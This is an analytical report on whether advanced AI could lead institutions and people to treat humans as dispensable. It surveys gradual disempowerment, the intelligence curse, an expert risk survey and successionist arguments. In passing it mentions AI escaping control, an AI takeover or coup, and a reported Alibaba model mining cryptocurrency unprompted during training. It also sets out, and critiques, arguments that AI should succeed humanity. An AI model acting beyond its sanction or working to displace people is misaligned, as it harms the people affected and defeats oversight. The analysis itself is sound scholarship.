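# Could advanced AI lead people to regard humans as dispensable?

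## What it would mean for people to be regarded as dispensable

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most paid work. Some writers fear that governments, companies and eventually ordinary people would then stop treating human beings as worth caring for. They predict a change in how people see one another and what they think they owe each other, and in the institutions that rest on those attitudes. This change would not require machines to turn hostile, and it would not mean that human beings were in fact worth less.

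Suppose AI companies bring in most of a country's growth and tax revenue, and the finance ministry has money for one large project. It can pay for a power station for new data centres, which will earn back the money within a few years, or rebuild the schools in a provincial town where no employer is waiting to hire the pupils. Nobody in the ministry dislikes the pupils, but the officials choose the power station, as they chose a similar project the year before. After twenty such budgets, they routinely speak of the town as an expense, and some of its residents have begun to half believe that it is one.

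### The phrase "anti-human future"

In spring 2026, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, warned of an "anti-human future" in interviews accompanying *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which he appears. Sam Harris (2026) questioned him at length in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, an episode of the podcast *Making Sense* released on 10 April. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a 2 April summary of Tristan Harris's appearance on another podcast, *Modern Wisdom*, had already used the phrase as a heading for a passage about the loss of agency, economic stability and quality of life. Other people may well have used the phrase earlier, since its words are ordinary.

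In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), his main argument is economic. He argues that AI companies have taken on more money and debt than subscriptions or advertising could ever repay, so their business only makes sense if they replace human labour outright, a market he puts at $50 trillion. Workers would then lose their bargaining power, and governments that no longer depended on their taxes would lose the incentive to spend on education, health care and childcare. He calls this the "intelligence curse", a comparison with oil states that he takes from an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. He still expects new cancer drugs and new materials to arrive in the same years in which most people lose their influence.

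Harris says that living off AI "leads you to a devaluing of humans" and tempts you to think of them as parasites. His evidence in The Singju Post's transcript is a few anecdotes. When asked about the energy that data centres use, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, remarked (in Harris's retelling) that growing a human takes a lot of energy too. People in technology call others "NPCs", the background characters of a video game. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated for 17 seconds, by Harris's count, when an interviewer asked him whether the human species should endure. Harris adds that two decades of social media have already left people distracted and lonely, and so less impressed by what a human being can be.

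These anecdotes are weak evidence. Someone can compare the energy costs of people and machines without thinking that people are only a cost, and a long pause before an odd question could mean several things. The anecdotes also concern a few rich men in one industry, whereas the prediction is about whole societies. They do show that the vocabulary exists and that influential people use some of it in public.

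The phrase also covers very different dangers, such as deepfakes, chatbots that feed delusions, and AI systems that slip out of control. When Liron Shapira pressed him for a number in *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, he put "more than 50%" on what he called the bad future, if nothing changes. Because the phrase is so broad, and Shapira had asked about doom in general, the figure is not an estimate of how likely people are to think less of one another.

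### Three ways of being dispensable

A person is *economically* dispensable when firms can produce goods and services without her. She is *politically* dispensable when those who govern do not need her, whether as a taxpayer, soldier, official or supporter. She is *morally* dispensable when others think she does not matter for her own sake. The worry is that if people become economically and politically dispensable, others will come to regard them as morally dispensable too. Most of the disagreement is over whether this last step would follow.

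No employer wants the labour of a retired bus driver of eighty-five, but she still votes, so politicians have some reason to court her. If she developed dementia, stopped voting and lived on a small pension that the state barely taxed, she would be of no economic or political use to any firm or government. Other people would still value her life. Her neighbours would be horrified if a hospital turned her away, and a court would treat her killing as murder like any other.

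Someone who takes the worry seriously has a fair reply. The bus driver lives among people who do work, who pay for her care out of their wages, and who expect to be old themselves one day. She also spent forty years earning her pension. Her case tells us that regard can outlast usefulness for a minority, and leaves open what would happen if nearly everyone were in her position and nobody had ever been in any other. Still, it blocks the short route from "not needed" to "not valued". Whoever asserts that step has to supply a mechanism for it. (Nor does being needed guarantee regard. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved.)

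Philosophers say that something has *instrumental value* if it is good as a means to something else, as money is, and *final value* if it is good for its own sake. A person can have both kinds of value to the same people: a nurse's colleagues need her to work her shifts, and they also care what happens to her. The worry about dispensability has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, people value each other for their own sake as much as before, but schools were built because educated workers were needed, and they are neglected once that need goes. In the stronger version, the final value that people see in each other declines too. The finance ministry begins with the weaker version and moves towards the stronger. Only the stronger version makes people morally dispensable, but the pupils' school is neglected in both, so the difference might not matter much to them.

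Hardly anyone would vote for the stronger version, so it would have to come about in some other way, such as *value drift*, a gradual change in what a society holds to be good that nobody need have chosen. In the example, no official decided to think less of the town. Drift is not bad in itself. Opinion in many countries has turned strongly against beating schoolchildren, and few people there want to reverse that change. A bad drift is tolerable because a later generation can usually reverse it. *Value lock-in* is a state in which a set of values has become very hard to change, for instance because the people who would object no longer have votes that count, or money or labor to withhold.

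The possibility of lock-in partly explains Tristan Harris's urgency. In April 2026, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he said people had 12 to 24 months to secure their political power while they still had it, and he spoke of "locking in" that power. He wants to lock in an arrangement modeled on Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Alaska's payments to residents, under which people could still revise their values. His only argument for the 12 to 24 months is the speed at which AI is improving, and it is hard to see how anyone could predict the timing so precisely.

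### Two neighbouring fears

The worry that people will be regarded as dispensable is separate from the best-known fear about advanced AI, which is that it will escape human control and take power for itself. The worry would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems do what people want. In The Singju Post's transcript, Sam Harris imagines that God handed us a superintelligence that does exactly what we want and never goes rogue. He says we would still face concentrated wealth, mass unemployment, the political instability that follows from both, and malicious use. A lower regard for people belongs on that list too, though he does not include it. In the example of the ministry, people make every decision and every machine does as its owner asks. Tristan Harris does not separate the two fears, although a reader could accept one and doubt the other.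 He moves in a few sentences from lost bargaining power to a model at Alibaba that, by his account, began mining cryptocurrency unprompted during its training.

Unemployment is also different from being regarded as dispensable, though the two are easy to confuse because Tristan Harris warns of both. Angelo (2026) reported his warning about unemployment in February, in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*. Losing a job means losing an income and an occupation. A society that pays the jobless well and listens to them has an unemployment problem, but it doesn't regard anyone as dispensable. Conversely, an employer can hold workers in contempt while depending on their work.

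The predictions of political upheaval and powerlessness are also in some tension. Harris believes that three years of 20% unemployment were enough to produce fascism in Germany, and he expects the United States and China to race each other into what he calls "mutually assured political revolution". A government cannot ignore people who can overthrow it, even if it doesn't need them. Mass joblessness might therefore give ordinary people more political influence at first, because governments would fear them. For them to become politically negligible, something else would have to change, such as a state learning to contain unrest without relying on human police and soldiers. The two predictions are compatible only if the upheaval comes first and the powerlessness later, and that transition needs a separate argument.

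### How experts rate the nearest catalogued risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. One of these, "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", is close to the subject of this report. Its definition describes AI that can produce economic or cultural value, such as art, music, writing, code and inventions, and so unsettles economic and social systems that rely on human effort. The definition also mentions reduced appreciation for human skills, disruption of creative and knowledge industries, and an increasingly uniform culture.

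The researchers used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. There were three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. For severity, experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. Fifty-one rated the devaluation of effort, fewer than for any other risk except environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to rights or democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organizations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

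Devaluation of effort was not among the experts' top five risks by severity, concern or probability of catastrophe. The five risks rated most severe under business as usual had mean ratings between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When all the experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most, the leading five each drew between 21.6% and 26.8% of the panel. With pragmatic measures in place, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was still above 10% for five risks and between 5% and 10% for the others, including devaluation of effort.

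The experts rated two related risks as worse. Saeri and colleagues list these separately as power centralization and "inequality and unemployment", and the experts gave each an 11% chance of catastrophe even with the measures. Power centralization also ranked fourth in severity and was the second most common choice as a top concern. So the panel was more alarmed by developments that could make people economically and politically dispensable than by the cultural change that might follow, though nobody asked the experts whether those developments would lead to that change.

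I would not read the lower rating as much of a verdict on the worry itself.

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, unequal treatment, and harm to civil rights and privacy, but not loss of standing in other people's eyes. An expert who expected people to think less of each other by 2030 could record this only through its effect on one of the ten. Saeri and colleagues concede that such thresholds are easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change, and five years is a short time for values to change. The survey could also overstate the risk, since experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

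The larger difficulty is that devaluing people's effort is different from devaluing people. Machines have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and nobody concludes that a grandmaster's pain matters less. Cheap AI illustration can lower both the price of an illustrator's work and the admiration it earns, while her friends, her doctor and the law treat her as they always have. The reverse can also happen, since audiences might pay well to watch human athletes and actors in a society that neglects everyone else. Devaluing effort would threaten regard for people where they base their self-respect, or their respect for others, on work. How much they do so is an empirical question, and the panel's ratings provide no evidence on it.

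People hold three competing positions on this question. The first is that institutions value people largely because they need them, and so will care less about people as they need them less. The second, successionism, is that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, or at least acceptable. The third is that human worth never depended on usefulness, so people cannot lose it by ceasing to be useful. Proponents of these positions disagree about whether human work would keep its market value, whether living with capable machines changes how people see each other, what happened to people in the past when others stopped needing them, how a lower regard for people could spread and become entrenched, and whose values the future should express.

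## The case that institutions value people because they need them

Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker feed us because it pays them, not out of kindness. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the same reasoning to governments. On this view, modern states educate their citizens and leave them fairly free partly because educated, free people make a state rich and strong. If so, citizens have reason to worry about anything that would make them unprofitable to the state, even if their officials are kind.

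Like the finance ministry example, this position does not require cynicism about individuals. But companies go bankrupt and states lose wars, and an institution that spends heavily on something without a return tends to lose ground to rivals that don't. Over a long enough period, what benefits an institution will shape its behavior more than what the people inside it feel. Caring for people has been unusually beneficial to institutions since the industrial revolution, but nothing guarantees that it will remain so.

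### How societies come to serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They assume that AI improves gradually, without a sudden leap in ability or a machine rebellion. They call an economy, a culture or a state "aligned", a word AI researchers normally use of machines, when it broadly produces what people want. People keep these systems aligned partly through *explicit* control, using deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also have *implicit* alignment because they depend on human work and thought.

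A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to shoot, and a carmaker that wants to hide a faulty brake needs its engineers to keep quiet. Nobody designed these checks, and they are easy to overlook because every large society has had them.

AI weakens implicit alignment directly, by replacing soldiers and engineers. It weakens explicit control less directly, because people need wages to buy things and election results need officials to carry them out, and AI can replace both the wage earners and the officials. Kulveit and colleagues add that some institutions already reward conduct that harms people, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a lender that profits from confusing its customers now has to rely on staff who may be slow at the work or ashamed of it.

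A bakery has to please people who can pay, and most people can pay because some other firm needs their work. If AI replaces the workers, wages shrink as a share of income and household spending determines less of what the economy makes. More orders come from companies that buy chips, power and land from each other. A firm that keeps people in charge out of loyalty loses to a faster competitor. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, and a severe one, in which people struggle to get what they need to live because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Economists disagree about whether wages would fall that far.

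Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons, and some historians trace the spread of the vote to the need for soldiers. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for office work and policing would not need people for any of this. Elections might continue, but voters would lose their other ways of putting pressure on a government, such as striking, refusing to pay taxes, or declining to carry out an order.

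### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

The argument about culture is the least familiar of the three and the most directly concerned with how people regard one another. It draws on theories of cultural evolution, in which ideas vary, spread and die out somewhat as organisms do. An idea depends on hosts to hold and repeat it, and until now every host has been human.

That has limited what a culture can contain. A story had to interest people enough that they retold it, and a way of life had to leave its followers able to continue it. A creed that forbade eating would soon die out with its believers. Kulveit and colleagues infer that the need for human hosts limits how far "anti-human ideologies" can go. The limit is loose, because a harmful idea can persist as long as it gains new followers faster than it ruins existing ones. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries,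 and the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, lasted more than two hundred years by recruiting converts.

Earlier inventions left this constraint in place. The printing press spread ideas further, but people still had to write the books and other people had to want them. AI could take over making cultural content, then selecting it, and finally transmitting it.

If machines only made the content, human taste would still filter it. Huge numbers of machine-written songs would compete for human listeners, who would keep the ones they liked. People would still be choosing even if some of the content exploited their weaknesses, as junk food does, or if some people found a machine companion that never tires of them easier to be with than a friend.

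Machines now help select which material spreads. Recommendation systems already determine much of what people see, and a chatbot answering a question selects which of many sources to mention. Material then spreads according to how these systems score it. The score may be only a rough measure of human interest, as screen time is, so material can spread that nobody would choose on reflection.

When machines also pass ideas on, an idea can survive without people who believe it. For example, people who think that treating frail old people is a waste of money have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so living by this idea hurts them too, and some will eventually turn against it. But if one AI system drafts a hospital's guidelines, another condenses them for the managers, and a later model learns from both texts, the idea can be passed on at every stage by systems that will never need the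 treatment. It can survive even if it persuades few people, as long as the systems that act on it keep repeating it.

This shows that a limit would disappear, but not that anti-human ideas would win. Machines that learn from human writing start with human ideas, including the idea that old people matter, and developers can adjust what their systems repeat. Such adjustments would protect people only as far as the developers' values were good, and they would give a few companies great power over what a culture remembers. For anti-human ideas to win, something has to favour them, and the obvious candidate is money. Where land earns more as a data centre than as a wheat field, the companies involved gain from any idea that makes the change look reasonable, and they can pay to spread it. Kulveit has since applied similar reasoning to the spread of successionist ideas.

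### How losses in one domain speed losses in the others

People now use one institution to correct another, as when voters get parliaments to regulate firms or newspapers embarrass ministers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these checks at once, because it replaces people in each institution. Companies that grow rich on AI can lobby for lighter rules and spend the resulting profits on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to loosen the rules further.

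They also describe how attempts to compensate can shift the burden from one institution to another. If wages collapse, people will ask the state to tax AI and share the proceeds. Their livelihoods will then depend on the state's willingness to listen, just when it no longer needs their taxes or labour. The payments may still be the right policy, but they would reduce people's protections from several to one.

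### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue more directly from the incentives of those who already hold power. They give two reasons why large organizations care about ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers, workers or customers, and they can affect whether leaders keep their positions, by voting or threatening revolt. AI would remove the first reason. Companies would stop hiring junior staff, then cut increasingly senior jobs until a few firms had no employees. Governments would rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use or supply them.

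This reasoning underlies the comparison with oil states that Tristan Harris borrowed. An oil state earns nothing by teaching a child who will never pay tax, so it may build the road from the wells to the port and neglect the school. Drago and Laine acknowledge that the record is mixed and that Norway has shared its oil wealth widely. They also propose a warning sign that anyone could check. They would conclude that the curse is taking hold when ordinary countries' government revenues start to look like those of the oil states, with AI in the place of oil. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

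They use the same reasoning against the hope that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may well insist on a human teacher, but a government with no use for educated workers has little incentive to fund the school. Companies would not need ordinary customers either. They could sell land, energy and machinery to each other and to a few very rich people, whose projects, such as colonizing Mars, could use almost any amount of production.

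In some ways AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its offices and guard its wells. But great wealth also makes generosity easier to afford. If an economy grew tenfold while its schools cost the same to run, the schools would take a tenth of their former share of income, and a weak sense of duty might be enough to keep them open. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point. A country that pays its citizens an income out of AI taxes could fall behind one that spends the money on more AI. The severity of the curse therefore depends on how close the competition is, and a state far ahead of its rivals could afford to look after people even if it got nothing in return.

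### What the authors would do about it

Drago and Laine want to keep people useful for as long as possible and use that time to spread ownership and repair democracy, a programme they call "avert, diffuse, democratize".

"Avert" means building defences against AI-assisted disasters, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They fear that a disaster would prompt governments to put all advanced AI under one central authority, which would then need nobody else. "Diffuse" means favouring tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them, and barring AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Later, each person would have an AI agent that closely matches her judgement and tastes and earns her an income. "Democratize" includes campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and possibly a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies.

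They admit that making people more productive is a stopgap. In April 2025 they estimated that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. They based this on a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time for METR's 80% measure at 4.2 months, which would shorten the estimate to about four years.

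The longer-term remedy has its own difficulty. If a woman's agent earns more when it ignores her judgement, her income comes from owning the agent and no longer from anything she contributes. It then depends on property law and the goodwill of the state, which is close to the dependence the remedy was meant to help her escape. Drago has since co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach fits the essays' advice that people should keep control of their own data and know-how. He discussed the approach in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

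Kulveit and colleagues are less committed to keeping people economically useful. They propose measuring how much influence people still have in each domain, limiting how much of it AI can take over, and strengthening the remaining channels for human influence. They also call for research into what keeps a whole society aligned with its members, though there is little earlier work to build on.

### From "not needed" to "not thought to matter"

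Both arguments predict that institutions would neglect people. They give little reason to think that people would also come to see each other as morally dispensable, which is the least defended step in both.

Kulveit and colleagues support this claim with their argument about culture. It explains how an idea that discounts people could survive without human believers, but explains less about why people would come to believe that idea.

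Drago and Laine come closest to defending this view when they ask whether economic incentives really shape a society. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that values change with technological revolutions. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, unlike the foraging societies before them, and industrial societies moved towards freedom once they needed educated workers and wealthy consumers. Drago and Laine also cite an example from McInnes and colleagues' work on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite in chariots. Inequality fell once iron could arm large numbers of ordinary men.

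These cases support a link between material conditions and values, but they are poor evidence for the missing step. Farming elites, like slaveholders, looked down on people they depended on, so their contempt seems to have been tied to the peasants' lack of power. Foragers, farmers and factory workers were all necessary to their societies, so Morris's history contains no period in which nearly everyone became unnecessary. If anything, it suggests that regard depends more on power than on usefulness, in which case political dispensability would be the greater danger.

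Drago and Laine also drop one of their own explanations without arguing against it. In one chapter they list three causes of states' growing concern for people: the moral and political changes of the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and incentives. They expect AI to help with wealth, reverse the incentives, and have "some complicated effect" on the moral changes. In the next chapter they say that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart", and list only money and the threat to power. They later grant that the Enlightenment mattered and say that material incentives greatly boosted it, which is plausible. But a belief that spread with the help of incentives may persist after the incentives have gone.

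The missing step in the argument might be psychological. In the ministry example, years of neglect lowered the town in the eyes of both the officials and its own residents. Drago and Laine touch on the residents' side when they remark that the feudal underclass mostly accepted its place because of its culture, and that a future underclass would too. A fuller account of this psychology could extend the argument from how institutions spend money to how people are regarded.

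### Would loyal AI be enough?

Critics have mostly attacked an earlier step, the claim that people would lose control at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss. It argues that human beings are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. An aligned AI could do better on every count and give people more effective control over their situation, as a good lawyer does for a client in a lawsuit. A person could also ask her AI whether a policy would leave her powerless in twenty years, and oppose it if so.

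Good advice does not solve every problem, however. Two rival shipping companies might each have an AI that is perfectly loyal to the owner and owes the crew nothing. If each AI correctly advises that replacing the crew is the best move whatever the other company does, and both owners follow that advice, both crews lose their jobs, even if the owners would have preferred that neither crew be replaced. Loyal AI would help here only if it also helped rivals make and keep agreements. Drago and Laine would welcome such tools but do not expect them before the curse begins to take effect.

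*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary, argues that the goal is demanding because people would have to keep effective control of the future while AI was more capable and competitive than them in essentially every domain, by a growing margin. According to the commentary, a future outside human control could still go well, but this would be very hard to arrange and is least likely if people lose control unintentionally.

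### Would people still own capital and vote?

People who earn no wages could live off capital. Everyone might hold shares in a fund that tracks the whole stock market, while the state taxed AI and voters decided how to divide the revenue. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that companies mostly do what shareholders want, even if the shareholders have little idea what goes on inside them. The commenter also asked at what point the predicted effects would amount to human disempowerment rather than a concentration of power among some humans. A family that owns nothing might see little difference between the two, but they call for different remedies, since people can negotiate with a human elite or vote to tax it.

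Drago and Laine expect that whoever holds significant capital when AI replaces labour will keep that advantage permanently, but many households hold very little. A stock market fund also excludes companies that never sell shares to the public, which could include some of the fastest-growing. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital would not prevent disempowerment. A share is a legal claim, worth something only if courts and police enforce it. The largest owners also need courts to respect property, so they might resist a precedent for cancelling anyone's claims, which would help small shareholders.

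The vote is the stronger protection. Politicians have reason to court people who do not work, as they did the retired bus driver, and if most people lived on public payments, a party that promised to abolish them would lose. Drago and Laine largely accept this. They think breaking the curse probably requires democracy, and note that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. They are pessimistic about countries where people have no real vote. There, AI surveillance could detect almost any threat to the regime, and cheap armed drones could make an uprising impossible. A democracy that lapsed into autocracy after automating its police might therefore be unable to return to democracy.

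### Could people notice and correct course?

An AI takeover or AI-assisted coup might become visible only once it is too late to stop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts this with gradual problems, which people could perhaps deal with as they emerge.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses sociology to develop the objection. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. He also doubts that AI would spread evenly. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and might cope better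 with the disruption, and China's government can control deployment directly. Countries would then follow different paths, and some could learn from others' mistakes. The reply about competition applies here too, since a country that holds back may fall behind.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of human influence with no realistic way of restoring it. Dependence on machines does not meet this definition by itself, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to take them back. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would keep that ability as they came to depend on machines.

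Society might not notice that something has gone wrong, because each step towards relying on AI can feel like a gain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. In that period, the people who rely most on AI may well be the most successful, and others will want to copy them. Many will also rely on a chatbot to understand what is happening to them. According to the study, deferring to a chatbot is not disempowering in itself, but becomes so when, for example, it distorts a person's view of reality or leads her to value judgements that are not authentically her own. If this were common, society would be worse at noticing the problem.

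Resistance also needs leverage. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also mentions Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use in their contract. They could hold up production by refusing to work because the studios still needed their scripts. Workers can bargain this way only while someone needs their work, so they would have to act before most of them had felt much loss.

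## The case that AI may rightly succeed humanity

Drago, Laine, Kulveit and his colleagues all assume it would be a loss if people ceased to matter. Successionists question that assumption because they think AI could replace humanity and be more valuable. They disagree about what would make it more valuable, so an objection that defeats one version of the view may not affect another.

### Machines as descendants

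In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He called these machines "children of our minds". Because they would grow out of us, learn our skills and share our goals, he expected us to want them to outdo us, as parents do. He wrote openly of a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*). When an interviewer objected that this would be our demise, he replied that a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of its parents either (exchange reproduced by Elon University).

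The comparison with children is comforting mainly because of facts about families that might not hold for machines. Parents usually die of old age, and having children doesn't make them die sooner. Moravec also assumes that the machines would share our values. If they didn't, the fact that we made them would be a poor reason to be glad that they replace us.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, makes a case that relies less on kinship. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. He also opposes fear-based centralized control of both AI and people. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

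Neither argument shows that AI should succeed humanity. Something can be inevitable and bad, as death from old age may be. If it were wrong to enslave an AI system, it would follow that we should free it or not build it, but not that humanity should make way for it. Sutton's endorsement of extinction is also conditional. He has said that human extinction would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, which leaves open what makes a universe good.

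Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He writes that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". This version of successionism values a successor for its intelligence and doesn't require it to be kind, happy or even conscious.

### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a higher standard for a successor. In the opening of a 2025 *Wired* report on one of his "Worthy Successor" symposia, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says that advanced AI should aim at a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to humanity as the one to decide the future of life. At a later symposium, he compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if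 it could take it much further and have experiences and forms of value that we cannot imagine.

Some successors would fail this test, and in a January interview with the writer Robert Wright (2026), Faggella discussed scenarios to avoid. But the torch has only instrumental value, so once another burns brighter, the only reason to keep the first is that it might still be useful. Anyone who thinks of humanity this way values people for what they carry, and so has already accepted part of what Tristan Harris fears. Faggella could answer that each of us is also part of the flame, because we are conscious too. People would then be valuable for their own sake, but he would still have to explain why the flame has to leave them behind to spread.

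### Merging with machines

Other people hope that humans themselves will become the successor. Elon Musk told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. Moravec expected many of our descendants to transfer their minds into machines. If the same people survived in new bodies, nobody would have been replaced, and the merger would be more like a medical treatment than a succession.

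Merging humans with AI could still end up replacing them, for two reasons. First, a computer copy of a mind may not be the same person. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* argues that if you could upload yourself, you could be in two places at once, which makes no sense for a self. Second, combining a human with an AI may not be worth it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that for about ten years after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period for AI in general to end before anyone can merge with it.

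Even if some people merged with AI successfully, everyone else might still be replaced. A biologist at one of Faggella's symposia, who was enthusiastic about merging, thought that only a select group would make it through the transition.

### More welfare from the same resources

The most carefully argued case comes from utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible, counting everyone's equally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, develop the case without accepting its most extreme conclusion. It runs roughly as follows:

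1. One future is better than another if it contains more welfare in total, no matter whose welfare it is.
2. Some digital minds would have welfare, and it would count as much as the same amount of human welfare.
3. Such minds could get far more welfare out of a given amount of resources than humans can.
4. Resources are limited, so digital minds cannot use whatever humans use.
5. The best future therefore gives everything to digital minds, apart from what humans need in order to be useful to them.
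6. We ought to bring about the best future we can.
7. So once humans are no longer useful, we ought to let digital minds replace them.

Shulman and Bostrom mostly defend the third premise. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list nine ways in which digital minds could achieve this. For example, software can be copied in moments, and a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours could have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. In their example, the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

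Other arguments concern the quality of experience. Evolution made our pleasures brief, because an animal that stayed satisfied after one meal would not look for the next. It may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the human brain were exactly the right size for producing welfare.

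To illustrate the argument, suppose an island's power station produces 1 million units of energy a year. Each year, a person uses 100 units of energy and has 1 unit of welfare, while a digital mind uses 1 unit of energy and has 2 units of welfare. The station can support 10,000 people, with a total welfare of 10,000, or 1 million digital minds, with a total welfare of 2 million. If one islander's energy goes to 100 digital minds instead, the world loses 1 unit of welfare and gains 200. The trade is the same for every islander, so the calculation gives no reason to stop before no people are left on the island.

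Each islander's welfare counts exactly as much here as the same amount of a digital mind's welfare, so the islanders are not morally dispensable. They lose because the digital minds' welfare outweighs theirs. Someone can therefore believe that people have final value and still be willing to let them disappear.

### Accepting less than the whole argument

Many people reject the first premise. Some philosophers hold that morality requires us to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people, so nobody has a duty to create digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom reply that, on a strict version of this view, we would also have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The view also no longer supports the objection once the digital minds exist, because their happiness then counts too. Under other moral theories, giving away everything you own goes beyond your duty,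 and taking everything someone else owns is wrong. The islanders would then be entitled to keep their property even if the minds could make better use of it.

Rejecting utilitarianism does not remove the problem. If a country paid every resident the same basic income and counted digital minds as residents, the digital minds could copy themselves until each payment was too small to keep a human alive. If they had votes, they would soon be a large majority and could rewrite the property laws. To prevent this, people would have to treat digital minds unequally or limit how many are created. Shulman and Bostrom think limits could be fair, because we would surely also regulate human reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

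They also propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would get almost everything she wants, and humans might do nearly as well as if they had kept everything, because the digital economy would be so large. They compare this to the way societies already protect groups that are expensive to support, such as the elderly and the disabled, since people would be economically dispensable but others would still look after them.

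The compromise is harder to justify to a strict utilitarian than the percentages suggest. Suppose the island's power station grows a thousandfold and the islanders keep only the energy they had before, which is now 0.1% of the total. Total welfare is then only about 0.1% below the maximum, but the shortfall is still 1.99 million units, the same as when the islanders used all the energy. A strict utilitarian cares about the number of units lost, so the smaller percentage makes no difference. Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise on other grounds, such as the chance that utilitarianism is wrong and the value of avoiding conflict.

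*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a single being, yet the first advantage they list is that digital minds could be very numerous. On the island, each digital mind is only twice as well off as a person, and most of their advantage comes from numbers. Someone might think that a being with a vastly greater stake should come before the woman on the island, and still deny that a hundred modest lives add up to a reason to let her die.

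### Who holds these views, and how firmly

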